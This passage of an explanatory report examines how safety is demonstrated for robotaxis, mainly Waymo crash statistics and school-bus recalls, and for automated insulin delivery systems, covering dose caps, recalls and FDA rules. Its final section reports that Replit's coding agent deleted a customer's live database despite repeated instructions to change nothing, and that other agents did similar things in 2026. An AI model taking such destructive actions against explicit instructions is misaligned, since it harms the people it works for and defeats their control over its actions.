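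Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 97 per cent below the human benchmark for single-vehicle crashes and 96 per cent below it for collisions at junctions, but only 48 per cent below it for rear-end crashes. Rear-end crashes therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all companies that report driverless crashes. It finds a pattern consistent with these reductions, but it cannot show how often crashes happen.

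### How much depends on the benchmark

Human drivers leave many crashes unreported. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against its cars. The difference in reporting is much larger for minor crashes. Two-fifths of the collisions Waymo reports changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour, and few people would call the police about those.

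The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles there and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reported reductions are 90 and 65 per cent. If the Los Angeles benchmark applied in San Francisco, the reduction there would be 73 per cent.

A subtler mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so dividing the national number of crashes by national mileage sets the human benchmark too low and makes robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are.

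A stricter comparison would be with sober, attentive drivers or with people in modern cars. Insurance data can be used for the second comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of the latest generation of cars, so modern vehicles explain little of the gap. Sober drivers are harder to use as a benchmark because nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

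The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22 per cent met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68 per cent lower than the rate for human drivers, which was 4.06 according to Smart Cities Dive. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

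The results vary more by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates lower than those of human drivers by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4 per cent higher, but there were few crashes to count. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable may explain the San Francisco result. That result is compatible with Waymo's 90 per cent reduction there, which covers only injuries rather than all reportable crashes. The variation between cities is a reason to trust the overall direction more than any single city's percentage.

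IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash description by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category but does not report them separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

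Let λ be the true number of fatal events per mile. If they occur independently, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). A rate so high that this probability is below 5 per cent is hard to reconcile with a clean record, so the upper limit is the rate at which it equals 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the rate of an event could be when none has been observed. After a million miles without an event, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below three per million miles, though it could still be above zero.

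The US road death rate was 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022 and has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show a rate below 1.34, a fleet would need to drive about 224 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000134) without a death. To show a rate below 1.1, it would need about 273 million. Waymo's total of 271.3 million lies between the two, so a record with no deaths would only just support the claim that its death rate is below the national average. One death would raise the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven. Waymo's upper limit would then be 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate.

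National figures are also a poor benchmark because they include rural roads and freeways, where people drive faster than on most of the streets in Waymo's comparison. Some deaths are also hard to attribute. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes an August 2026 crash in Dallas in which a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The sequence resembles the start of the Cruise accident. Waymo's method includes such crashes regardless of who caused them, which keeps the company from excusing its own cars but may add deaths that no robotaxi could have prevented.

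Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety*. With a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, they found that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 test cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the rate is much harder than bounding it. An estimate accurate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, because the random error in a count shrinks only with its square root:

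(1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, and 96 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 8.8 billion miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before sale. Waymo's commercial fleet has since accumulated miles much faster than 100 test cars could, driving more than 90 million in the first half of 2026. Claims Journal has reported plans to expand the fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. At five times the current pace, the fleet would take nine or ten years to drive 8.8 billion miles. But most of this evidence arrives after the public has started to bear the risk, so it cannot justify the first decision to remove the driver.

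### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Aviation limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours, a rate far too low for any road fleet to demonstrate. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis driving day and night would need about 86 years, with no change to the software. If Waymo's cars average 15 miles per hour, their whole record is about 18 million hours, less than 1% of the hours needed.

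Two papers from 1993 established that there is no easy way round this. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a range of beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with evidence. If the observer initially considers every rate equally plausible, the probability that a system which has survived t hours will survive another t hours is:

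∫e^(−2λt)dλ ÷ ∫e^(−λt)dλ = (1 ÷ 2t) ÷ (1 ÷ t) = 1/2

This is where Bloomfield and Rushby get the even chance they cite in their argument for guards. A thousand hours without failure supports a prediction for roughly the next thousand hours, but provides little evidence about the next million.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two possible ways to reduce testing. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, but they found that this still takes far too much testing. The other is to run several independently written programs and let them outvote a faulty one. The reliability estimate then depends on the programs failing independently, and proving this at such low failure rates would take as much testing as proving the reliability of a single program.

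### What other evidence can add

Before a driverless car goes into service, its developers run simulations, analyse hazards and test components. Conservative Bayesian inference is a cautious way to combine what they learn with the car's driving record. An assessor needs to state only one belief about the failure rate rather than a full range, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that this system will never cause the failure". The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to driverless cars.

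Let θ be the initial confidence that the failure rate is effectively zero, and p the highest acceptable rate. In the worst case, all remaining doubt falls on a rate just above p, since among the unacceptable systems that one is the likeliest to survive a test. After n miles without failure, the confidence that the rate is acceptable is then at least:

θ ÷ (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The table shows the miles necessary for 95 per cent confidence when p is the 2022 US death rate.

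| Initial confidence (θ) | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 384 million |
| 50% | 220 million |
| 90% | 56 million |

An assessor who begins with even odds needs almost as many miles as the rule of three requires, and a sceptic needs more. Strong prior evidence cuts the required distance to a quarter. A rate of exactly zero is unrealistic because other people can hit the cars. But if the assessor is instead 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most a tenth of the national one, the required distance changes little, to 62 million miles.

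Even with 90 per cent initial confidence that a system meets a target of one failure in a billion hours, about 750 million hours of operation are still needed to confirm it. Nearly all the assurance for such a target therefore has to come from the design.

The method's value depends on whether the initial confidence is justified. Waymo cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is reasonable evidence that the software avoids the mistakes people make. However, a set of human crashes leaves out those that only a robotaxi would cause, such as when a Cruise car moved again with a pedestrian underneath it.

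### From minor crashes to fatal ones

Because deaths are rare, their rate could be estimated from the more common injuries, but only if the ratio of fatal to minor crashes stays the same. Waymo's figures allow a partial test of this assumption. If serious crashes had fallen by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes, Waymo would have had about ten. It had three, and a count that low would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times. Serious crashes therefore fell by more than injury crashes overall.

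A plausible reason for this is that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, are never driven drunk and require passengers to wear seat belts. Speeding, impairment and unbelted passengers are among the main causes of death in crashes involving human drivers. Waymo's death rate is therefore probably well below that of human drivers on the same streets, but the size of the difference can't be calculated reliably from a proportion that has already shifted once.

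The inference fails altogether for a rare defect that is deadly when it occurs. A defect that killed one person every 100 million miles would have added about three crashes to Waymo's 183 with injuries, which is well within normal variation. Injury statistics would still have shown a reduction of about 80 per cent, even though the defect alone would have produced a death rate close to the national rate.

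### New software and new roads

Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software. The company correctly says that splitting the record by version would weaken the statistics, and adds that recent miles make up most of the record. It evaluates each new release separately before deployment. Combining versions is harmless as long as no update makes the cars worse, but an update in 2025 made them worse.

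NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of what happened. The company had long designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, and this feature worked properly until a software update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The update was dated 20 August 2025 and was in wide use by mid-September. After it, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting behind a school bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on.

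Waymo recorded the first such event on 22 September and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. No collision occurred, so the defect does not appear in the crash figures. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, when they analysed why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often. Police issued 12 citations for it between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, so the faulty release drove perhaps 16 million miles. Even if nobody died in that distance, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the release's death rate at about 19 per 100 million miles, 14 times the national rate. The much longer record of earlier versions did not rule out a fault in this release.

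The correction may not have been enough. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The NTSB is also examining the Austin incidents. NHTSA opened another inquiry in January 2026 after a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

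New roads raise the same problem as new software. So far the results have carried over well between cities. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 80 per cent after 7.1 million miles and is 82 per cent after 271 million, even though the fleet entered new cities in between. The evidence for any one new city is thinner. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and drivers no better than average would have none about 15 per cent of the time.

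The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo considers its mileage there too small. Waymo's next recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 driving systems that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports several cases of cars passing ramp closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. Reducing the operational design domain in this way is often the fastest protection available, because engineers do not need to understand the fault first.

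### One defect in every car

All 3,067 vehicles in the school-bus recall had the defect. Human drivers' mistakes are largely separate, and thousands of drivers don't change their habits on the same day. Shared defects matter for the statistics because the rule of three and the usual confidence intervals assume that events are independent.

Here is an invented example. A regional emergency occurs once every ten years on average, and in it one in every 100 of a fleet's 4,000 cars kills someone. If the fleet drives 200 million miles a year, the long-run rate is:

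40 deaths ÷ 2 billion miles = 2 deaths per 100 million miles

This rate is worse than the national average, yet the fleet has a 90 per cent chance of getting through any particular year without such a death. A regulator who applied the rule of three to 200 million miles without one would wrongly put the upper limit at 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. The number of separate emergencies the fleet has come through matters here, and mileage is a poor measure of it. San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, which left robotaxis blocking streets, was one such emergency.

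Shared software also makes defects faster to correct. Waymo changed the behaviour of its whole fleet in 12 days, and no campaign could retrain human drivers so quickly. The benefit depends on finding the defect before it does serious harm, so reports of violations and near misses are more useful for this purpose than crash counts.

### Safer than human drivers, or free of unreasonable risk

Many people think robotaxis are safe enough once they kill and injure fewer people than human drivers do. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a RAND model in which deploying cars only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years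 for much better ones. If the cars really are safer, more people die when deployment is delayed, and those deaths are just as real even though nobody can name the people who would have been saved.

Critics, including Streetsblog USA, object that human driving is a low standard. Road deaths in the United States have hardly fallen in a decade. Koopman and Widen raise the more fundamental objection that a low total can hide an unreasonable risk in a particular situation or a transfer of harm from one group to another.

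Waymo's data show no transfer of harm to the groups it reports. Injury crashes fell by 93 per cent for pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists. The data cannot show whether harm has shifted to smaller groups, such as children getting off a school bus, because too few of them appear in the crash records of either humans or robotaxis. Their safety depends on hazard analysis, in which someone identifies the hazard and checks the car's behaviour.

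Waymo's conduct supports the stricter goal. Before the school-bus recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and it decided on a recall although no one had been hurt. Waymo also says that it relies on its safety case, not its crash comparison, to establish what level of safety is reasonable. The safety case has to show an absence of unreasonable risk. A lower crash rate than that of human drivers should be treated as a minimum for every fleet, and a company that meets it should still remove the known dangers that it can.

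### What the rules require

Britain has written both goals into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must set safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads become safer overall. The Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to travel with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so repeatedly passing stopped school buses would count against it even without a collision. The government plans to implement the full system in the second half of 2027. Waymo's comparison would not by itself show that its vehicles meet the British standard, because its benchmark includes careless and drunk drivers.

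UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. These systems must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation uses models of a competent and careful driver to define what is preventable. A manufacturer therefore cannot make up for failing in one such scenario by doing well in others. The UN's vehicle forum has since worked on wider rules for automated driving, based on a safety case and monitoring vehicles in use.

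US regulators act mainly after something has gone wrong. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and lights. Companies do not have to pass a federal driving test before operating driverless cars, though states such as California require permits. Companies must report crashes, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, so it does not have to show that a robotaxi is worse than a human driver. However, it must first learn of the defect. In the school-bus case, NHTSA opened its first investigation after public reports of cars breaking the law in front of children.

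## Automated insulin delivery: limiting what an algorithm may do to its user

An automated insulin delivery system measures a person's glucose every few minutes and uses the readings to adjust insulin delivery. Most users have type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes little or no insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to clear the dosing algorithm before a company can sell it, whereas robotaxi software needs no federal approval. Designers also limit the dose so that a wrong calculation is less likely to kill the user. These limits mainly guard against overdoses, but recent recalls list far more injuries from undelivered insulin than from overdoses.

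### Sensor, algorithm and pump

The sensor is a thin filament under the skin that measures glucose in the fluid between cells, typically every five minutes. The algorithm runs on the pump or a phone. It predicts future glucose levels and calculates a dose, which the pump delivers under the skin. A dose keeps working for several hours, so its effect shows up slowly in later readings. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning users still enter their meals, because insulin given after glucose starts to rise acts too late to prevent a peak.

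Too much or too little insulin can kill the user. An overdose can make someone confused or unconscious within an hour or two. *FDA recall Z-1751-2026*, AI Analytics' copy of a recall record for Medtronic pumps, lists seizure, coma and death among the possible results. A shortage usually takes longer to become dangerous. Without insulin the body burns fat for fuel and the blood turns acidic, a condition called diabetic ketoacidosis. The fuller copy of the Medtronic notice on It's Recalled lists ketoacidosis and death as possible results of under-delivery. Pumps use only fast-acting insulin, so users have no long-acting reserve, and ketoacidosis can develop within several hours of an interruption.

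Stopping the pump is a safe state for only a short time. It is the right response to falling glucose, but a pump that stays off all night can put its user in hospital.

### From a lost connection to a wrong dose

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), the order that regulates these algorithms, identifies 12 risks, including inappropriate doses, hidden software flaws, lost communication and user errors. The main hazards differ in whether they raise or lower the dose.

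| Hazard | Immediate effect | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads too high | The user gets unneeded insulin | Low glucose |
| Sensor reads too low | The system withholds insulin | High glucose |
| Double dosing | A second dose arrives while the first is still working | Low glucose |
| Lost connection | The algorithm has no current reading | Either |
| Blocked or leaking tube | Insulin does not reach the body | High glucose |
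| Wrong settings or handling | Doses are too large, too small or badly timed | Either |

A manufacturer's instructions can lead users to handle a pump incorrectly. An FDA recall record describes an error in the Czech user guide for a Tandem Diabetes Care pump. The guide told users to check that the tube was connected to the body when it had to be disconnected, so anyone who followed the instructions could have received an unintended dose.

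Another Tandem recall illustrates the whole chain from fault to harm. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), the fault was a defect in version 7.9 of the pump software. It had no effect unless the sensor lost its connection and the user's glucose was above 255 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) at the start or end of the gap. The software then filled the gap with an incorrect trend, which was the error. The failure occurred when Control-IQ+, Tandem's dosing algorithm, used that trend and delivered too much or too little insulin. The harm could be severe low glucose from too much insulin or severe high glucose from too little.

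Tandem phoned affected customers on 28 February 2025 and told them to turn off Control-IQ+. Their pumps could still deliver insulin from a preset personal profile. The record covers only 85 pumps of the Mobi model, though the t:slim X2 had the same defect.

### Bounds on the dose

The simplest protection is a fixed maximum dose. The software reduces any larger command to that maximum, whatever the sensor reads.

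Designers prevent double dosing with an allowance for insulin that is still active, often called insulin on board. The following figures are an invented illustration and not medical advice. Suppose a person's glucose is 250 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The correct dose is:

(250 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2.8 units

If 30 per cent of the dose acts in the first hour, glucose falls to 208 and 1.96 units have yet to act. An algorithm that ignored those units would calculate a second dose of 1.96 units, and the two doses together would lower glucose to 12, a potentially fatal level. Subtracting the units that have yet to act reduces the second dose to zero.

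The system can also suspend insulin when it predicts low glucose. Some controllers only stop and restart the flow, and the FDA's *Product Classification* database lists them in their own category. In February, the FDA cleared Medtronic's version, which suspends insulin based on a prediction (FDA, 2026).

If the sensor signal disappears, the system can return to a preset rate. The Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump worn on the skin, does this after 20 minutes without readings, according to an FDA clearance summary republished by Innolitics. It then delivers no more than the user's preprogrammed background rate until a valid reading arrives. This will not correct high glucose, but it prevents both a complete stop and a large dose based on old data.

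Alarms alert the user to problems the software cannot fix by itself. The user may have to eat sugar, replace a tube or check the sensor against a fingertip blood test. This protection depends on someone noticing the alarm and responding correctly, as Boeing assumed pilots would, and many alarms sound while that person is asleep.

### A false high reading, with and without a cap

Suppose the sensor reads 100 mg/dL too high. This example is also illustrative, not medical advice. It keeps the same target and sensitivity to insulin, assumes that 30 per cent of each dose acts in each of the first three hours, and leaves out food, background insulin and the body's own defences.

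The person's true glucose is 150 but the sensor shows 250, so the algorithm calculates 2.8 units of insulin when 0.8 would be enough. With a cap of one unit per hour, the pump delivers the 2.8 units in stages instead of all at once.

| Hours | Capped dose | Sensor reading with cap | True glucose with cap | True glucose without cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 250 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 235 | 135 | 108 |
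| 2 | 0.8 | 205 | 105 | 66 |
| 3 | 0 | 163 | 63 | 24 |

The cap delays the fall below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low glucose, by almost an hour. It doesn't change the total insulin dose, because the false reading persists and the algorithm keeps delivering the rest of the 2.8 units. Unless someone intervenes, glucose falls towards 10 mg/dL with or without the cap.

The other automatic protections may not help either. When the person's true glucose is 63, the sensor shows 163, so neither the low-glucose alarm nor the predictive suspension responds. This is a common-cause failure, because the dosing algorithm and the checks on it all rely on the same faulty sensor. The user can still notice symptoms and do a fingertip test, and the cap gives them more time to do so.

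A limit on the total over several hours would leave more time before glucose fell too low. If the algorithm could add only one unit in any four hours, true glucose would still be 100 after four hours. The algorithm would then respond to the false reading by adding another unit, and glucose would fall below 70 about six hours after the first dose, compared with about three under the hourly cap. But a tighter limit also leaves more high glucose untreated when the sensor is right. A person whose glucose really was 250 would come down only to 200 in the first four hours unless they gave more insulin by hand.

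Sensors sometimes read falsely high. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* describes such a defect in a small number of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors in 2024. Cardiovascular Business' *Safety update* reports two injuries and no deaths.

### What a randomized trial can show

Closed-loop control, in which the algorithm adjusts the insulin, clearly improves glucose levels. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues assigned 112 people to an earlier version of Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without closed-loop control. The main measure was time in range, the share of the day that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It rose from 61 to 71 per cent in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59 per cent in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6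 hours a day.

Participants typically kept the closed loop running 90 per cent of the time. Nobody in either group had a serious episode of low glucose, and one person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis.

A trial of this size cannot show that deaths are rare. The closed-loop group contributed about 56 person-years. No one in it had a serious low-glucose episode, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one per 19 person-years. The same limit applies to any other event that did not occur. To show a death rate below one per 1,000 users a year, researchers would need about 3,000 person-years without a death, or 6,000 people in the closed-loop group for six months. They would need even more to show that the algorithm caused fewer deaths than ordinary pumps.

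Other trials give some reassurance that automation was not the cause of severe events. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, found that severe low glucose and ketoacidosis were uncommon and showed no consistent link to automation. In one six-month trial, four severe low-glucose events occurred with the closed loop and three without it. The trials' investigators attributed ketoacidosis to failures of the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body, or to people not using the device as intended. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, a 12-week trial, gives the same explanation for the ketoacidosis that one of its 46 closed-loop users developed.

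The patient's safety depends on the whole system, even when the algorithm has not calculated a wrong dose. If a tube fails, the algorithm may keep commanding insulin that never reaches the patient, who is relying on the automation to manage the problem.

### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

Most commercial controllers rely on rules and explicit models of how insulin affects glucose, but researchers at the University of Virginia tested a neural network. UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* describes the study as the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas. Veeva's registry entry, *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, describes a design in which fifteen participants used the network for 18 hours and the university's established algorithm for comparison, in random order. According to the review *Artificial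 Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, time in range was 86.1 per cent with the network and 87.5 per cent with the older algorithm. Time below 70 mg/dL was also nearly equal, at 1.9 and 1.8 per cent. The network needed a sixth of the computation, which matters for a small battery-powered pump.

A later system, AIDANET, uses a neural network to compress an existing controller, much as researchers did with the ACAS Xu table. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a pilot trial by Pryor and colleagues in which six adults used AIDANET for a week in everyday life. The network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for its predecessor. Without any information about meals, it kept participants' glucose in range 67.7 per cent of the time.

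Pryor and colleagues also compared the network's commands with the original algorithm's. The difference was less than 0.032 units in 99 per cent of cases, and there was none when glucose was below 70. This is good evidence that the network copies the algorithm closely, but some of the differences in the other 1 per cent could be dangerous. A separate cap on the dose would limit the harm they could do, and nobody would need to understand the network to apply it, provided that a series of capped doses could not add up to an overdose.

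These trials provide even less evidence about rare events than the six-month trial does, because they covered only 270 hours of use for the first network and six weeks for AIDANET. Pilot studies like these can test whether a controller works at all and whether a longer trial is worth running.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, is further from routine use. Developers cannot let it learn by overdosing real patients, so they train and test it on simulated ones. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, describes an early controller tested on virtual patients who ate without telling the system. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) uses the method to recommend doses from glucose-sensor data.

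Recent designs add explicit safeguards around the learned part of the controller. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, name safety as one of the obstacles to clinical use and propose a mechanism that guides the controller in advance and corrects it afterwards. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a conventional model-based method and a limiter. However, simulations reproduce only the hazards their designers include, so they omit a torn tube unless someone programs it.

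### What the FDA requires

US law puts a new type of medical device in class III, the strictest class, unless the FDA decides otherwise. In December 2019 the FDA placed Control-IQ in class II, with "special controls" that became the rules for all similar algorithms. The manufacturer of a later device can use a simpler procedure if the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets those controls.

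Under the FDA order, a manufacturer must trace every identified hazard to a protective measure and show that the measure works in the final design. It must also supply clinical data from representative users and a study of whether they can operate the device safely. Several rules deal with failures between devices:

- Treatment must remain safe when a connection fails and when it returns.
- The controller must keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified limits.
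- It may use only types of sensor and pump that the FDA has found suitable.
- It must record commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

The requirement about data outside the limits would stop a reading of 5,000 mg/dL, but not the false 250 in the worked example, because 250 is a plausible value. The order sets no maximum dose and no acceptable probability of death, whereas aviation sets a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. It repeatedly requires whatever is "appropriate, as determined by FDA". This lets reviewers adapt the requirements to each design, but outsiders cannot tell from the order how much risk the FDA accepts.

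The FDA can also require data collection after sale to monitor rare adverse events, which small trials can miss. When the agency authorised the first controller, it warned that wrong calculations and delayed insulin could still occur, according to MobiHealthNews.

Software changes can introduce new faults into a device that has passed all these checks. The 2022 order requires a means of updating the controller that keeps it safe and effective. Under the general rules, a manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and how they could affect risk. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Such plans suit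 learned controllers, which developers may want to retrain as data accumulate, but the tests have to cover the conditions that would expose a new fault.

Tandem's updates show how hard that can be. The defect in version 7.9 appeared only when a connection was lost while glucose was high, and the FDA attributed it to a software design change. In August 2025 Tandem began another recall, of versions 7.9.0.1 and 7.10.1. These versions could trigger an unexpected automatic dose when used with one type of sensor, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*. RegDataLab lists 122,958 affected units. A software update also introduced Waymo's school-bus defect.

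### Injuries from missing insulin

The counts below come from manufacturers' reports to the FDA. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) covers the most recent recall. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* covers sensors, its *Insulin Pump Recall* covers tubeless pumps, and Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* covers a phone app.

| Product and date of count | Fault | Injuries | Deaths | Source |
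|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem Mobi pump, October 2026 | False blockage alarm stops insulin | 1,248 | 0 | Newsroom America |
| Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, January 2026 | Readings too low | 860 | 7 | FDA |
| Omnipod 5 pump, April 2026 | Torn tube leaks insulin inside the device | 476 | 0 | FDA |
| Tandem t:connect app, April 2024 | Pump may shut down unexpectedly | 224 | 0 | Cardiovascular Business |
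| Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, September 2024 | Readings too high | 2 | 0 | Cardiovascular Business |

Only two of these 2,810 injuries involved a fault that leads to too much insulin. The table does not include every recall, and its counts are not rates, because the products had different numbers of users. A report also does not prove that the fault caused the injury. Many users of the Abbott sensors had no automated pump and chose their own doses. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that about 3 million sensors were affected and that none of the deaths occurred in the United States. Caps may also partly explain the imbalance by preventing overdoses that would otherwise have appeared in the table.

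But a cap on the dose could not have prevented the other injuries. When a sensor reads too low, it leads a person or an algorithm to withhold insulin, so every dose stays well below the maximum. Predictive suspension can make this worse by stopping insulin in response to a low glucose level that does not exist.

When a tube leaks, the allowance for active insulin can also cause the algorithm to hold back the next dose, because it counts insulin that leaked into the pump's casing as delivered. The Omnipod recall notice warns that some leaks trigger no alarm, so users may notice only that their glucose stays high despite more insulin.

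In the Mobi recall, the hazard was a protective response. A pump should stop when its tube is blocked, because pressure can build up behind the blockage and release a large dose when it clears. The faulty pumps detected blockages that did not exist and stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Someone who slept through the alarm could go without insulin for hours, so in the 2004 vocabulary the response was fail-halt but not fail-safe.

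Two other faults in Tandem pumps involved the parts that warn the user. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes software that could wrongly detect a failure of the Mobi's vibration motor, which signals alerts, and stop insulin delivery. HCAM's *FDA Alert* lists 59 reported injuries linked to a speaker problem in the t:slim X2 that could also stop delivery. A pump that cannot sound an alarm is dangerous, but stopping delivery exposes the user to the harm the alarm is meant to prevent.

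Designers could also set a lower bound on insulin delivery, such as a limit on how long the pump may suspend delivery before it returns to the preset rate. This would help after a false low reading or a false alarm, but it would do harm if glucose really were low. It would not help if the tube were torn or the battery empty. For those failures, users need a separate supply of insulin and a way to measure glucose without the sensor. In its recall instructions, Tandem tells users to carry backup supplies at all times.

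## Replit's coding agent: deleted data and actions that cannot be undone

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, whose website lets people build apps by describing them, deleted a customer's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The customer recovered the data. Other agents deleted live data in 2026, and not every owner got everything back. A coding agent writes software and runs commands, and it can do whatever its permissions allow. Its designers therefore have a harder time listing the ways it could cause harm than the designers of an insulin controller, which can only raise, lower or stop a dose.

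### The deletion at SaaStr

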